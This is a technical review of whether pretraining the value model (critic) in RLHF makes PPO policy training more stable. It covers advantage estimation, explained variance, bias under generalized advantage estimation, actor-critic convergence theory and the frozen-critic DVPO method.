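# Pretrained value models and the stability of policy training in reinforcement learning from human feedback

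## How a value model takes part in training, and what the claim says

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators compare answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they would prefer. The language model then writes answers, receives scores from the second model, and shifts towards the kind of answer that scores well. The same loop works with scores from a rule, such as one that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem.

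In the classic form of the loop, a value model, or critic, predicts from a partly written answer how well that answer will turn out. The training algorithm uses the prediction to decide which tokens (words or pieces of words) to encourage. The critic usually learns alongside the language model, but some researchers argue for training it beforehand. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, write that a pretrained value model "helps the policy model converge more stably", and they credit the finding to a 2024 paper by Noukhovitch and colleagues, *Language model alignment with elastic reset*. Their sentence leaves open whether the value model keeps learning once the language model starts training, what kind of critic it should outperform, and what "stably" means. How to interpret the evidence depends on these details.

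### From preferences to policy updates

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, for continuing text in a given style and for summarising. The three-step form that later work assumes comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT.

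In the first step people write example answers, and developers fine-tune a pretrained language model to imitate them. This gives the supervised model. In the second step labelers rank several answers to the same prompt (between four and nine, for InstructGPT), and developers train a reward model on the rankings. A reward model is a language model whose output layer gives a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a finished answer y. For each pair of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training minimises

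−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so the zero point is arbitrary.

The third step is the reinforcement learning. The policy (the language model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability) starts as a copy of the supervised model and writes answers to new prompts, for which nobody supplies labels. It receives the reward model's score minus a penalty:

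R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the supervised model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy exploring instead of collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues apply the penalty at each token but add the reward model's score only at the end of the answer.

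The usual algorithm for the updates is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed on simulated robots and video games. For every token in a sampled answer PPO needs an advantage, A, an estimate of how much better that token is than what the policy does on average at that point. A positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. Let ρ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. PPO then maximises the average, over all tokens, of

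min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A )

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, the objective offers no further gain for pushing a good token above 1.2 times its old probability, or a bad one below 0.8 times. Taking the minimum makes the objective pessimistic, since a change that makes matters worse still counts in full. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the best result, PPO averaged 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without any limit.

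The 2017 PPO paper also tests a KL penalty in place of clipping. It penalizes distance from the previous policy, which limits the size of a single update. This penalty is easy to confuse with the one in RLHF, which penalizes distance from the supervised model and so limits total drift over the run.

Clipping limits the size of an update but does not affect its sign. The sign comes from the advantage, which is calculated using the value model's predictions.

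### Why a reward model is not a value model

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, and a rule gives a score of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. So far, the policy has written "17 × 24 = 340 +".

The return is the total reward the response ends up with, here 1 or 0. A value model predicts the expected return. If this policy continues from this point many times and reaches 408 in four cases out of five, the value of the unfinished line is 0.8. In symbols, V(s) = E[G | s], where s (the state) is the prompt plus the text so far, G is the return, and the average is over all the ways this policy might continue. For a weaker policy that gets the addition wrong half the time, the same text has a value of 0.5.

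A reward model, unlike a value model, judges a finished answer. A finished "408" deserves the same score regardless of who or what wrote it. In *V0*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) distinguish an outcome reward model, which approximates the true reward after the answer exists, from a value model, which has to anticipate how capable the policy is before the answer exists.

A reward model can score an unfinished answer such as "17 × 24 = 340 +", but it is trained to score only complete answers, so its training doesn't determine what that score will be. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) argues that such scores tend to be too low, and lower the earlier the text breaks off, because the text looks more incomplete. In this example, "340 +" is a rather good start, even though it would be a hopeless final answer.

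Value depends on the policy, so the correct prediction changes whenever the policy does. An online critic, which learns during reinforcement learning, must therefore keep adjusting its predictions. Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic its own network, the same size as the policy, because value updates could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training if the two shared parameters.

### From predictions to advantages

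The simplest way to use a return is to credit it to every token in the answer. This works on average, but it is noisy because a mistake at the end also penalizes sensible early steps. Subtracting a baseline from the return reduces the noise, and it leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline depends only on what came before the token. V(s) is the natural choice for this baseline.

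The exact advantage of a token a is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the expected return after the policy chooses that token. In text generation, the next state is the current text with the token added, so Q equals any immediate reward plus the value of the longer text.

To continue the example, suppose each number is one token and the policy writes "68" five times out of six, after which it succeeds with probability 0.95. One time in six it writes "58", after which it succeeds with probability 0.05, because it occasionally corrects the error. The weighted average of these probabilities is 0.8, which is the value before the token is written. Subtracting 0.8 from each probability gives an advantage of +0.15 for "68" and −0.75 for "58".

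Nobody has these exact numbers during training, so the algorithm has to estimate them. One estimate is the temporal-difference error,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

in which rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount on later rewards, normally 1 for language models. It compares the prediction after the token with the prediction before it. With a perfect critic it gives +0.15 and −0.75 here, straight away, without any need to see how the answer ends. This is bootstrapping: the critic's own later prediction stands in for the rest of the answer. The danger is plain enough. If the critic wrongly puts the value after "58" at 0.9, the error comes out at +0.1 and training encourages the mistake.

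The other estimate is the Monte Carlo return, which is the return observed at the end of the answer, minus V(sₜ). The token "68" gets +0.2 if the answer ends correctly and −0.8 if the last line is garbled, even though the token didn't cause that error. Over many samples the estimates average to the correct +0.15, but any single one may be far off.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, slides between the two estimates:

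Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, only the first temporal-difference error remains. At λ = 1, with γ also at 1, all the intermediate predictions cancel and the formula reduces to the observed return minus V(sₜ). An inaccurate critic then adds noise but does not bias the average update. At any λ below 1, it does bias the average update. The 2015 paper treats this bias as worse than noise because, even with unlimited samples, it can prevent training from converging or make it converge to a poor solution.

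Yuan and colleagues describe λ = 0.95 as the common default in RLHF. At that setting, a temporal-difference error 100 tokens later has a weight of about 0.6 per cent, so in a long answer the advantage of an early token depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions. A bad critic can therefore harm training much more at 0.95 than at 1.

Training the critic involves the same choice. It minimises the squared difference between V(sₜ) and a target, which may be the plain observed return, as in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), or may mix in the critic's own later predictions, as in the PPO recipe in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026). An implementation can use a different λ for training the critic than for training the policy.

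To judge a critic, researchers often report explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for:

EV = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

A value of 1 means that the predictions match the returns exactly, except possibly for a constant offset, which the formula ignores. A value of 0 means that the critic predicts no better than a constant. Negative values mean that it does worse, and they have no lower limit. *T1* (2026) trains an agent on tasks in a computer terminal. Its critic without pretraining started at −33.6, which means that the variance of its errors was about 35 times the variance of the returns, and it stayed negative for 30 of the 58 logged steps. A pretrained critic never went negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

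Critic-free methods do not use a value model. The best known, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes critic-free methods as the default in current practice.

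### Three versions of the claim

In the mildest version, pretraining gives the value model a better starting point, and the value model keeps learning during policy training. Yuan and colleagues do this in VC-PPO. They sample answers from a fixed supervised policy and train the value model on Monte Carlo returns until it converges. PPO then starts from the saved value model and updates it together with the policy.

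Papers use the word "pretraining" for very different amounts of training. *Le Critique* (2026) uses 20 steps but recommends a longer run on answers from several policies. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the critic alone for 200 steps, and *T1* makes one pass over a whole set of tasks. The data also vary. *S3AC* (2026) compares a critic pretrained on answers from policies of different strengths with one pretrained only on the initial policy's answers. The critic pretrained on more varied answers made more accurate predictions early in the run and led to a higher final score within the same number of policy updates. The gap in accuracy narrowed as the other critic adapted, as one would expect if the benefit comes mainly at the start.

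A second version freezes the value model and uses it only as a baseline. Zhang and colleagues built V0 for prediction at the prompt, before the policy has written anything. It takes as input a list of earlier prompts with the policy's successes and failures on them, and estimates the chance of success on a new one. Its weights never change, but its prediction can still follow the policy, because the list changes. A sequel puts that prediction into the baseline. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, compute the advantage of an answer, up to a scaling factor, as

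A = r − [ w · (average score of the samples) + (1 − w) · V ]

and let the weight w grow when the samples contradict the prediction. So this is a frozen baseline with a safeguard, and the actual score r remains in every advantage.

In the third version, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO) by Huang and colleagues, a frozen value model supplies the whole advantage, and no reward model scores the policy's answers during training. (The survey by Yang and colleagues uses the same abbreviation for a different method.) The sentence about converging "more stably" comes from the description of Huang and colleagues' method.

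The effect of an error in the value model depends on how training uses the model. A critic that keeps learning can correct the error. If the model is a frozen baseline that depends only on the prompt, the error adds noise to the policy updates. If a frozen model supplies the whole advantage, the error biases the updates throughout training, and no observed score counteracts it. Good results for VC-PPO, whose critic keeps learning, therefore do not show that freezing is safe. Nor can good results for a frozen baseline justify dropping the reward, since that method still uses it.

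### Compared with which critic?

"Learned alongside the policy" also covers more than one thing. In some experiments the online critic is a copy of the language model with a new, randomly initialised output layer, usually called a value head. *T1* and *Le Critique* both build their critics in this way. The body of such a critic already has the language model's knowledge, but the head has none, and the head dominates the early updates. When *S3AC* measured this on a model with 35 billion parameters, the head had 2,048 parameters and accounted for over 99 per cent of the squared gradient norm in the first ten critic updates. (The gradient norm is the overall size of the change that an update calls for.)

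In RLHF, researchers have long initialized the critic from the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues did so, as did Ouyang and colleagues, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* does the same. Ouyang and colleagues kept their reward models to 6 billion parameters because training at 175 billion could be unstable, which made the larger models less suitable as a value function.

A critic that starts from the reward model is not strictly "from scratch", because it has already trained on the task using human preferences, though only on finished answers. If value pretraining beats it, then training on unfinished answers prepares a critic better than training on finished ones. That result is narrower than "pretraining beats no pretraining", but arguably more useful, since it concerns what practitioners actually did. Beating a critic with a randomly initialized head is easier, and the result is less informative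 for practitioners.

Other comparisons include no online critic. Zhang and colleagues report that V0.5 converges faster and scores higher than GRPO and one of its variants. This result bears on whether a pretrained value model is worth having, but it does not show that pretraining beats joint training, because neither GRPO nor the variant trains a critic.

### What "converges more reliably" can mean

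Papers in this area use at least six measures, often under the one word "stability":

- Fewer crashes. Yuan and colleagues describe PPO runs in which answers became abruptly shorter soon after training started and accuracy fell with them, a failure known here as length collapse. *EasyPPO* (2026), which treats the critic as a major source of instability, asks whether a run stays healthy over its full length.
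- Less spread between runs that differ only in their random seed. This is perhaps the most literal sense of "reliable", and it needs repeated runs, which are expensive. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with different seeds and the same β sometimes ended at quite different KL distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold the distance steady.
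- Less oscillation within a run, in the reward or the success rate.
- Smaller gradient norms. Pan and colleagues track these as a sign of noisy updates. A small norm is ambiguous, though, because a policy that has stopped learning has one too.
- Fewer steps to a plateau. Huang and colleagues count the steps until the reward curve peaks. Strictly this is speed, and a run can be quick to peak and then collapse.
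- A higher final score. It is the easiest result to report and the furthest from stability. Some papers give the best validation score of the run, as Pan and colleagues and *EasyPPO* do, and a best score can hide a later crash altogether.

A method may do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a claim of stability means little unless the reader knows which measure it is based on.

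Much of the evidence also comes from outside human feedback, from tasks with verifiable rewards. Yuan and colleagues train on competition mathematics with a rule that checks the answer. Pan and colleagues use grid puzzles, simulated web shopping and mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues use mathematics alone. The main exception is Huang and colleagues, who train on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers from several models with quality scores. The difference matters for the claim because a reward model only approximates what people prefer, so a policy can converge very smoothly on answers that the reward model scores too highly. A rule that checks a final answer is hard to exploit, so a rising score usually means the policy is improving.

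## Theory: when a value model steadies policy updates

For the plain policy gradient, a little algebra shows why an inaccurate critic only adds noise to the updates when λ = 1 but biases them when λ < 1, and how large each effect is.

### Why a baseline leaves the average update alone

The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the expected return fastest. Training estimates it from samples. For each token a that follows the text s, the estimate multiplies the advantage by the score, ∇ log π(a | s), which is the direction that makes that token more likely. At λ = 1 with no discounting, the advantage is G − V(s), so the critic contributes −V(s) times the average score. That average is zero:

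Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so when the parameters change, the changes in these probabilities add up to zero. V(s) multiplies that whole sum, so it adds nothing to the expected gradient, even if V(s) is inaccurate. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give this proof for any function of the state in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods*. Schulman and colleagues' paper on generalized advantage estimation has a slightly more general version, in which the baseline may depend on everything that happened before the token.

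The arithmetic example shows the cancellation in numbers. The policy writes "68" five times out of six and then succeeds with probability 0.95. Otherwise it writes "58" and succeeds with probability 0.05. Take a single parameter, the log-odds of "68" against "58". Its score is 1/6 when the policy writes "68" and −5/6 when it writes "58". With any baseline b, the average update is

5/6 × 1/6 × (0.95 − b) − 1/6 × 5/6 × (0.05 − b) = 5/36 × 0.9 = 0.125

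A critic that predicts 0.8 here gives the same average update as one that predicts 0 or 50. But a prediction of 50 would make the individual updates so large that estimating the average would take an enormous number of samples.

The proof requires that the critic's prediction not depend on the sampled token or on what came after it, a condition that is easy to break by accident. Schulman and colleagues therefore update the policy using the critic as it was before training on the latest batch. If the critic trained on the batch first, it would fit some of the random variation in those answers' returns. In the extreme case, it would fit every return perfectly, all the advantages would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing. Yuan and colleagues also compute the advantages before updating either network. A pretrained critic meets the condition at the start of a run because it learned from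 other answers.

PPO also departs from the plain policy gradient after the first step on each batch, once the probability ratio ρ is no longer 1. Clipping then affects positive and negative advantages differently, and an advantage's sign depends partly on the baseline, so a bad critic can shift the average update even at λ = 1. This shift should be small as long as the policy changes little between batches, but it makes PPO's update only approximately unbiased.

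### How much noise a critic adds or removes

Pan and colleagues work out when a critic is better than a constant baseline. Write V^π(s) for the true value and V̂(s) for the critic's prediction. Then

G = V^π(s) + noise and V̂(s) = V^π(s) + e(s)

where the noise comes from the random choice of later tokens and e(s) is the critic's error. Three variances matter. R is the variance of the noise, P_A is the variance of the critic's error, and P_B is the variance of the true values from one state to another.

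With a constant baseline, the advantage varies because of both the noise and the differences between states, so its variance is R + P_B. With the critic as baseline, V^π(s) cancels and leaves the noise minus the error, with variance R + P_A. Putting both into the definition of explained variance gives

EV = 1 − (R + P_A) / (R + P_B) = (P_B − P_A) / (P_B + R)

The denominator is positive, so explained variance is above zero exactly when P_A is smaller than P_B, which is also when the critic reduces the variance of the advantages.

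Suppose the reward is 0 or 1 and the true value is 0.3 in half the states and 0.7 in the other half. The noise variance R is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in every state. The true values each differ from their mean of 0.5 by 0.2, so P_B is 0.2² = 0.04.

| Baseline | Variance of the critic's error | Variance of the advantage | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.5 | – | 0.25 | 0 |
| Perfect critic | 0 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
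| Critic with error of standard deviation 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Critic with error of standard deviation 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

A perfect critic removes only 16 per cent of the variance left by a constant baseline, about as much as sampling 19 per cent more answers would, but a critic's errors can increase the variance without limit. A critic whose error has a standard deviation of 0.2 gives the same variance as the constant baseline. At a standard deviation of 1, the variance is 1.21, nearly five times that of the constant baseline.

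In general, the variance with the critic is 1 − EV times the variance with a constant baseline. At λ = 1, the critic that started without pretraining in *T1* would give about 35 times the variance of a constant baseline. If the theory is a fair guide, value pretraining helps mostly by preventing such increases in variance early in training. A constant baseline would also prevent them, without any pretraining. Pan and colleagues' method therefore uses the average return of the batch as the baseline when EV is zero or below, and the critic otherwise.

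The gain is larger when states differ more. If the true values were 0.05 and 0.95, a perfect critic would cut the variance from 0.25 to about 0.05. States can differ because some prompts are far harder than others, but a method that averages several answers to the same prompt accounts for this without a critic. Only a critic can add a prediction that changes during an answer. Pan and colleagues' algorithm computes explained variance over answers to one prompt, so their comparison includes only differences that arise during an answer. Before the first token, all answers to a prompt share the same state, P_B is zero, and no critic can do better than the right constant.

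The noise from a critic's errors can also grow with the length of the answer. If a critic is off by the same amount at every token, the noise in the update is that amount times the sum of all the scores in the answer. The sum averages zero, but its variance grows with the number of tokens, like a random walk. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, trace the collapse of long training runs to noise that accumulates in this way. In their runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, training went well until the gradient norm surged and performance fell, while a baseline designed to reduce the noise kept the norm steady. The baselines they criticise are averages over groups of answers, not critics, so their result supports the claim that noisy updates can lead to collapse but doesn't show how often a critic is the source of the noise.

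### What explained variance leaves out

The formula for explained variance requires the critic's error to be unrelated to the noise in the returns. The error can depend on the true value, because the true value cancels in G − V̂(s). For example, if a critic predicts 0.4 and 0.6 where the true values are 0.3 and 0.7, its error depends entirely on the true value. The formula still holds, with an error variance of 0.01 and an advantage variance of 0.22.

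Another result in the same paper, the best blend of the critic and the batch average, also depends on the critic's error being independent of the true value. Pan and colleagues give the average a weight of P_A / (P_A + P_B), which is 0.2 for the timid critic. The blend then predicts 0.42 and 0.58, which are further from the true values than the critic's own predictions. Their algorithm avoids this problem because it switches between the two baselines instead of blending them.

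Breaking the condition that the formula does need is more serious, because it makes the critic look better than it is. Suppose the critic has trained on the current batch and fitted half of the noise in each return. In the 0.3 and 0.7 example, explained variance rises to 0.79, though even a perfect critic can reach only 0.16 on new answers, and the average policy update shrinks by half. High explained variance indicates a good critic only if it is measured on answers that the critic has not trained on.

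Explained variance does not detect a constant offset. A critic that is 0.5 too low everywhere has an error variance of zero and the same explained variance as a perfect critic. But its advantages are 0.5 too high, so their average square is 0.21 + 0.25 = 0.46, against 0.25 for the constant baseline. Each update then pushes up the probability of most of the tokens the policy sampled. These effects cancel over many batches, but not within one. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch's mean advantage, which removes a constant offset but not one that varies with position in the answer.

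The theorem also assumes that the batch average is known exactly. In the example, an average over eight other answers has an error variance of 0.25 / 8, or about 0.03, which is nearly as large as the 0.04 that a perfect critic could remove. With small groups, a mediocre critic may therefore help more than the theorem suggests. Pan and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that explained variance from a finite batch is itself an estimate, but they do not bound how often it has the wrong sign.

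The variance of the advantages does not determine the variance of the policy updates, because the update multiplies each advantage by a score, and scores differ in size. Li and colleagues explain that the baseline with the least noisy update weights each return by its squared score, so in general it is not the value function. In the arithmetic example, the rare token "58" has a score five times as large as that of "68", so its updates cause most of the noise. The best baseline is 0.2, although the true value is 0.8. The variance of the advantage is 0.16 with either baseline or with none, but the variance of the update for a single sample is 0.007 with a baseline of 0.2, 0.012 with no baseline, and 0.057 with the true value.

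So an update can be noisier with a perfect critic than with no critic. In this example, one token is both far more likely and far better than the other. If the two tokens were equally likely, the true value would be the best baseline. Schulman and colleagues say that using the exact advantage gives "almost the lowest possible variance", which is a reasonable rule of thumb but not a theorem. Explained variance is more useful for detecting a badly wrong critic than for choosing between two decent ones.

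### Below λ = 1, errors become bias

For λ below 1, the critic enters the advantage in more than one place. If its error in state s is e(s), the error in the advantage of a token at step t is

−e(sₜ) + (1 − λ)[ e(sₜ₊₁) + λe(sₜ₊₂) + λ²e(sₜ₊₃) + … ]

The first term depends only on what came before the token, so it cancels on average, as it does at λ = 1. The terms in brackets depend on later states, which contain the token. If the critic overrates the text after one token but not after another, the estimate wrongly favors the first token, and more samples will not remove this bias.

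How much this matters depends on how long the error lasts. Suppose the critic rates the text after "58" at 0.9 when the true value is 0.05. With λ = 0.95, making this mistake only in the next state raises the advantage of "58" by about 0.04, from −0.75 to −0.71. If the answer were much longer and the critic repeated the mistake over the next 100 tokens, the advantage would rise by about 0.84, to +0.09, and the policy would learn to write "58" more often.

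When λ is below 1, a constant offset in the critic also becomes a bias, whereas at λ = 1 it adds only noise. For a token with n more tokens to follow, the formula reduces to −λⁿ times the offset, because the answer ends with a real reward that the critic cannot distort. If the critic is 0.3 too low everywhere and λ is 0.95, the token that ends the answer gets an undeserved 0.3, while a token with 100 more to follow gets 0.002. This difference rewards the policy for stopping. At λ = 1 both tokens get 0.3, so the offset does not favor stopping.

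This bears on the length collapse that Yuan and colleagues attribute to a critic that is initialised from the reward model and gives low values early in the answer. As the values rise along the answer, early tokens get advantages that are too high, and the model comes to favour them. But if every possible token at a given position got the same excess advantage, the excess would cancel out, so much of the harm probably comes from stopping and continuing getting different amounts.

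### The fading reward

A smaller λ also weakens the direct link between a token and the final reward. At λ = 0.95, the reward's weight halves about every 13.5 tokens, falling to about 0.006 after 100 tokens and about 5 × 10⁻²³ after 1,000.

This need not be a problem for the policy. If the critic is accurate, its prediction changes at the token that matters, and the advantage reflects that change immediately. But if the critic's training targets use the same λ, the target for an early token consists almost entirely of the critic's later predictions, which may be wrong. If the critic had to learn each position separately, each round of training would carry information about the final reward back by roughly 1/(1 − λ), or 20 tokens. A neural network generalises across positions and should do better, but the early tokens of a long answer can be several thousand tokens from the reward.

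Yuan and colleagues therefore train the critic at λ = 1, on the observed returns, and keep λ = 0.95 for the policy to reduce noise. They add that targets built from the critic's own predictions tend to make training unstable, because each update to the critic changes the targets. Schulman and colleagues tried both kinds of target on simulated robots and noticed no difference in performance. But their robots earned a reward at every step, so the critic did not depend on a single score at the end.

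Yuan and colleagues justify using two values of λ by stating that "plugging in an arbitrary value function does not introduce additional bias". They write the advantage as a weighted average of n-step returns minus the critic's prediction for the current state, then correctly remove that prediction by the baseline argument. But every n-step return except the one that runs to the end of the answer contains the critic's prediction for a later state, and those predictions stay in the formula.

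Schulman and colleagues set out the conditions. The part of the advantage that is not a baseline must be an unbiased estimate of the expected return after the token. That is true at λ = 1 for any critic, and below 1 only if the critic is exact. (An inexact critic could meet the condition by luck, if its errors happened to cancel.)

A more charitable reading is that training the critic with a different λ adds no new kind of bias. This is true, and the method doesn't depend on the stronger claim that an arbitrary critic adds no bias. That claim would undermine the case for value pretraining, because it would rule out the failure the paper sets out to explain, in which a critic that starts from the reward model biases the advantages.

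### A critic that follows a moving policy

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed policy. During training the policy changes, and the correct values change with it. Konda and Tsitsiklis give the classic treatment of this problem in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They let the actor (the policy) and the critic (the value model) learn at the same time but on two time scales. Both step sizes shrink over time, but the actor's shrinks faster, so the ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's goes to zero.

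For example, the actor's step size could be k^(−0.9) at update k and the critic's k^(−0.6). After 10,000 updates the actor's steps are about 6 per cent of the critic's, and after a million about 1.6 per cent. The policy then changes slowly enough for the critic's predictions to converge to the right ones for it, and the error in the actor's gradient shrinks towards zero. With a critic trained at λ = 1, the true gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero. With a lower λ, the guarantee is only that the true gradient gets below any chosen threshold if λ is close enough to 1.

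*Non-asymptotic Convergence Analysis of Two Time-scale (Natural) Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) later derives a convergence rate for the critic's error. It finds that most of the error comes from the policy's drift, and that this part shrinks with the ratio of the two step sizes.

A simple model shows what pretraining can change. Suppose the critic corrects 5 per cent of its error in each round, while the change in the policy adds 0.002 to it:

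new error = 0.95 × old error + 0.002

The error settles at 0.002 / 0.05 = 0.04 wherever it starts. A critic that starts with an error of 0.5 is still at 0.20 after 20 rounds, while a pretrained one that starts at 0.05 is at 0.04. After 100 rounds both are at about 0.04. A faster critic would change the limit: if it corrected 10 per cent per round, the error would settle at 0.02. (A frozen critic corrects nothing, so in this model its error keeps growing.)

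Value pretraining is in effect an extreme separation of time scales, done once, before the policy's first step. Wu and colleagues describe the repeated version, in which the critic learns from scratch before every policy update, and call it sample-inefficient. They also distinguish an error that training cannot remove, the gap between the true values and the best predictions a critic of a given form can make. Pretraining gives the critic a better starting point but does not remove this error either.

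This theory fits PPO loosely. Konda and Tsitsiklis assume a linear critic, and their journal version, *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, states that the critic's features must cover those that determine the policy's gradient. Nobody designs a language-model critic to meet that condition. The step sizes also differ. In Pan and colleagues' PPO runs, the critic's learning rate is between 2.5 and 10 times the policy's, but the theorem requires that ratio to grow without limit. *Single-Timescale Actor-Critic Provably Finds Globally Optimal Policy* (2020) counts PPO among the practical algorithms that do not slow the actor in this way.

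The critic also doesn't strictly need to learn faster than the actor. That paper proves convergence without an ever-slower actor, and *A Small-Gain Analysis of Single Timescale Actor Critic* (2022) studies proportional step sizes with one critic update for each actor update. It also notes that the classic approach of slowing the actor so the critic can catch up slows convergence. In *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022), the policy learns faster than the critic, and the algorithm still converges when a table stores a separate entry for each state. Keeping the critic faster is therefore a good rule under particular assumptions, but a run that breaks it may still converge.

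These theorems do not guarantee convergence to the best policy. Konda and Tsitsiklis prove convergence to a point where the gradient vanishes, and there may be many such points, some much better than others. A critic's early errors could therefore affect the final policy even after the critic has recovered. If a bad critic teaches the policy to give short answers in the first 50 steps, the policy seldom writes long ones afterwards. The critic then learns accurate values for that policy, but the policy has few long answers to learn from. A better starting point for the critic could thus raise the final score without changing the critic's long-run error.

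Pretraining the value model cannot make up for a bias that continues throughout training. Wang, Lin and Zhang (2023), in *Warm-Start Actor-Critic*, prove a similar limit for a pretrained policy. Even when the initial policy is good, the gap between the learned policy and the best one stays above some positive amount if later updates have non-negligible bias. They do not analyse a pretrained critic, but the same reasoning suggests that one whose errors persist at λ = 0.95 would keep misdirecting the policy, however smooth the first few hundred steps were.

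## Theory: what follows from freezing the value model

Once frozen, a value model can no longer correct its errors. The main case for freezing it anyway comes from Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who argue that an online critic in RLHF can learn only what it could have learned beforehand from the preference data. They described DVPO in February 2025 in *Lean and Mean* and presented a revised version of the paper at ICLR 2026 as *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*.

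### How DVPO works

DVPO starts from the data normally used to train a reward model, which consists of prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected answer. Each answer needs a single number as its return. Huang and colleagues either train a reward model first and use its score, or give the preferred answer +1 and the rejected one −1. The second method needs no reward model, but the return then depends on which answers were paired, so an excellent answer gets −1 if the other was slightly better.

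They then train a "global value model" on every token of these answers. It predicts an action value, Q(τ, s, a), the expected return after the policy adds token a to the text s. The extra input τ is a sample of question–answer pairs from the policy, which should indicate what kind of writer it is. For each token, training minimises the squared temporal-difference error

[ r + Q(τ, s′, a′) − Q(τ, s, a) ]²

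where s′ is the text with the token added and a′ is the next token of the recorded answer. The reward r is zero until the last token, where it equals the answer's number and there is no later prediction to add. So the last token learns from the label, and every earlier token learns from the prediction for the token after it. If this works, Q approaches the average label of the recorded answers that continue from that point.

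Policy training begins once the model is frozen. The policy writes answers to new prompts, the frozen model makes a prediction for each token, and PPO uses that prediction as the advantage:

Âₜ = Q(τ, sₜ, aₜ)

Training uses no reward at the end of the response and updates only the policy. It needs three models in memory (the policy, the frozen value model and the reference model), whereas PPO needs four.

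For every token before the last, this amounts to generalized advantage estimation with λ = 0 and no baseline. It removes the noise from the rest of the answer, but the full error in the value model's estimate of the next state enters the update as bias.

The missing baseline adds some noise, since every token on an easy prompt gets a high advantage and every token on a hard one gets a low advantage. The first version of the paper uses batch normalisation to reduce this noise, subtracting the batch's mean prediction and dividing by the standard deviation. Huang and colleagues introduced it because mostly positive data can push predictions to extremes. But if all predictions in a batch lie between 0.79 and 0.81, dividing by the standard deviation spreads them out again, and errors of 0.01 then move the policy as much as real differences did earlier.

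It is unclear how much τ affects the model's predictions. The method section says the model depends on the policy through τ, but a later analysis calls the model "policy-agnostic" and attributes its accuracy to that. An appendix describes each training example as a question, an answer and a score, with no sample answers. Without τ, a model cannot identify which policy is generating the answer, so it predicts an average over the policies in the data. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in V0 by giving the model the policy's earlier results as input.

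### No new labels, but new answers

The first argument for freezing the value model is that training it online adds no new human feedback. Annotators label the data before training starts, and an online critic learns from the scores of a reward model trained on those same labels. Huang and colleagues conclude that training a reward model and then deriving a value model from it is "informationally equivalent" to training the value model directly.

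This is right about people's preferences. But a value depends on two things, how good each possible ending is and how often the policy writes it:

V(s) = Σ π(ending | s) × r(ending)

The labels give information only about the reward r. The correct value also depends on the policy π, so it changes when π changes, even if r is perfectly known. An online critic gets no new labels, but it does get new answers with scores, which carry information about π. In principle, one could compute the value from the policy's weights and the reward model without sampling, but in practice one estimates it by sampling.

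In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examine the same argument in a related setting. They prove that, under idealised assumptions, scoring the policy's own answers with a fixed reward model leads to the same policy as training on the preference pairs directly. In their summarisation experiments, however, scoring the policy's own answers gave a win rate 10 to 12 points higher at every dataset size they tried. Both methods used the same starting model, preference data and algorithm, direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. One method trained on the original pairs. In the other, the policy wrote 25 answers per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom answers formed a new pair for training.

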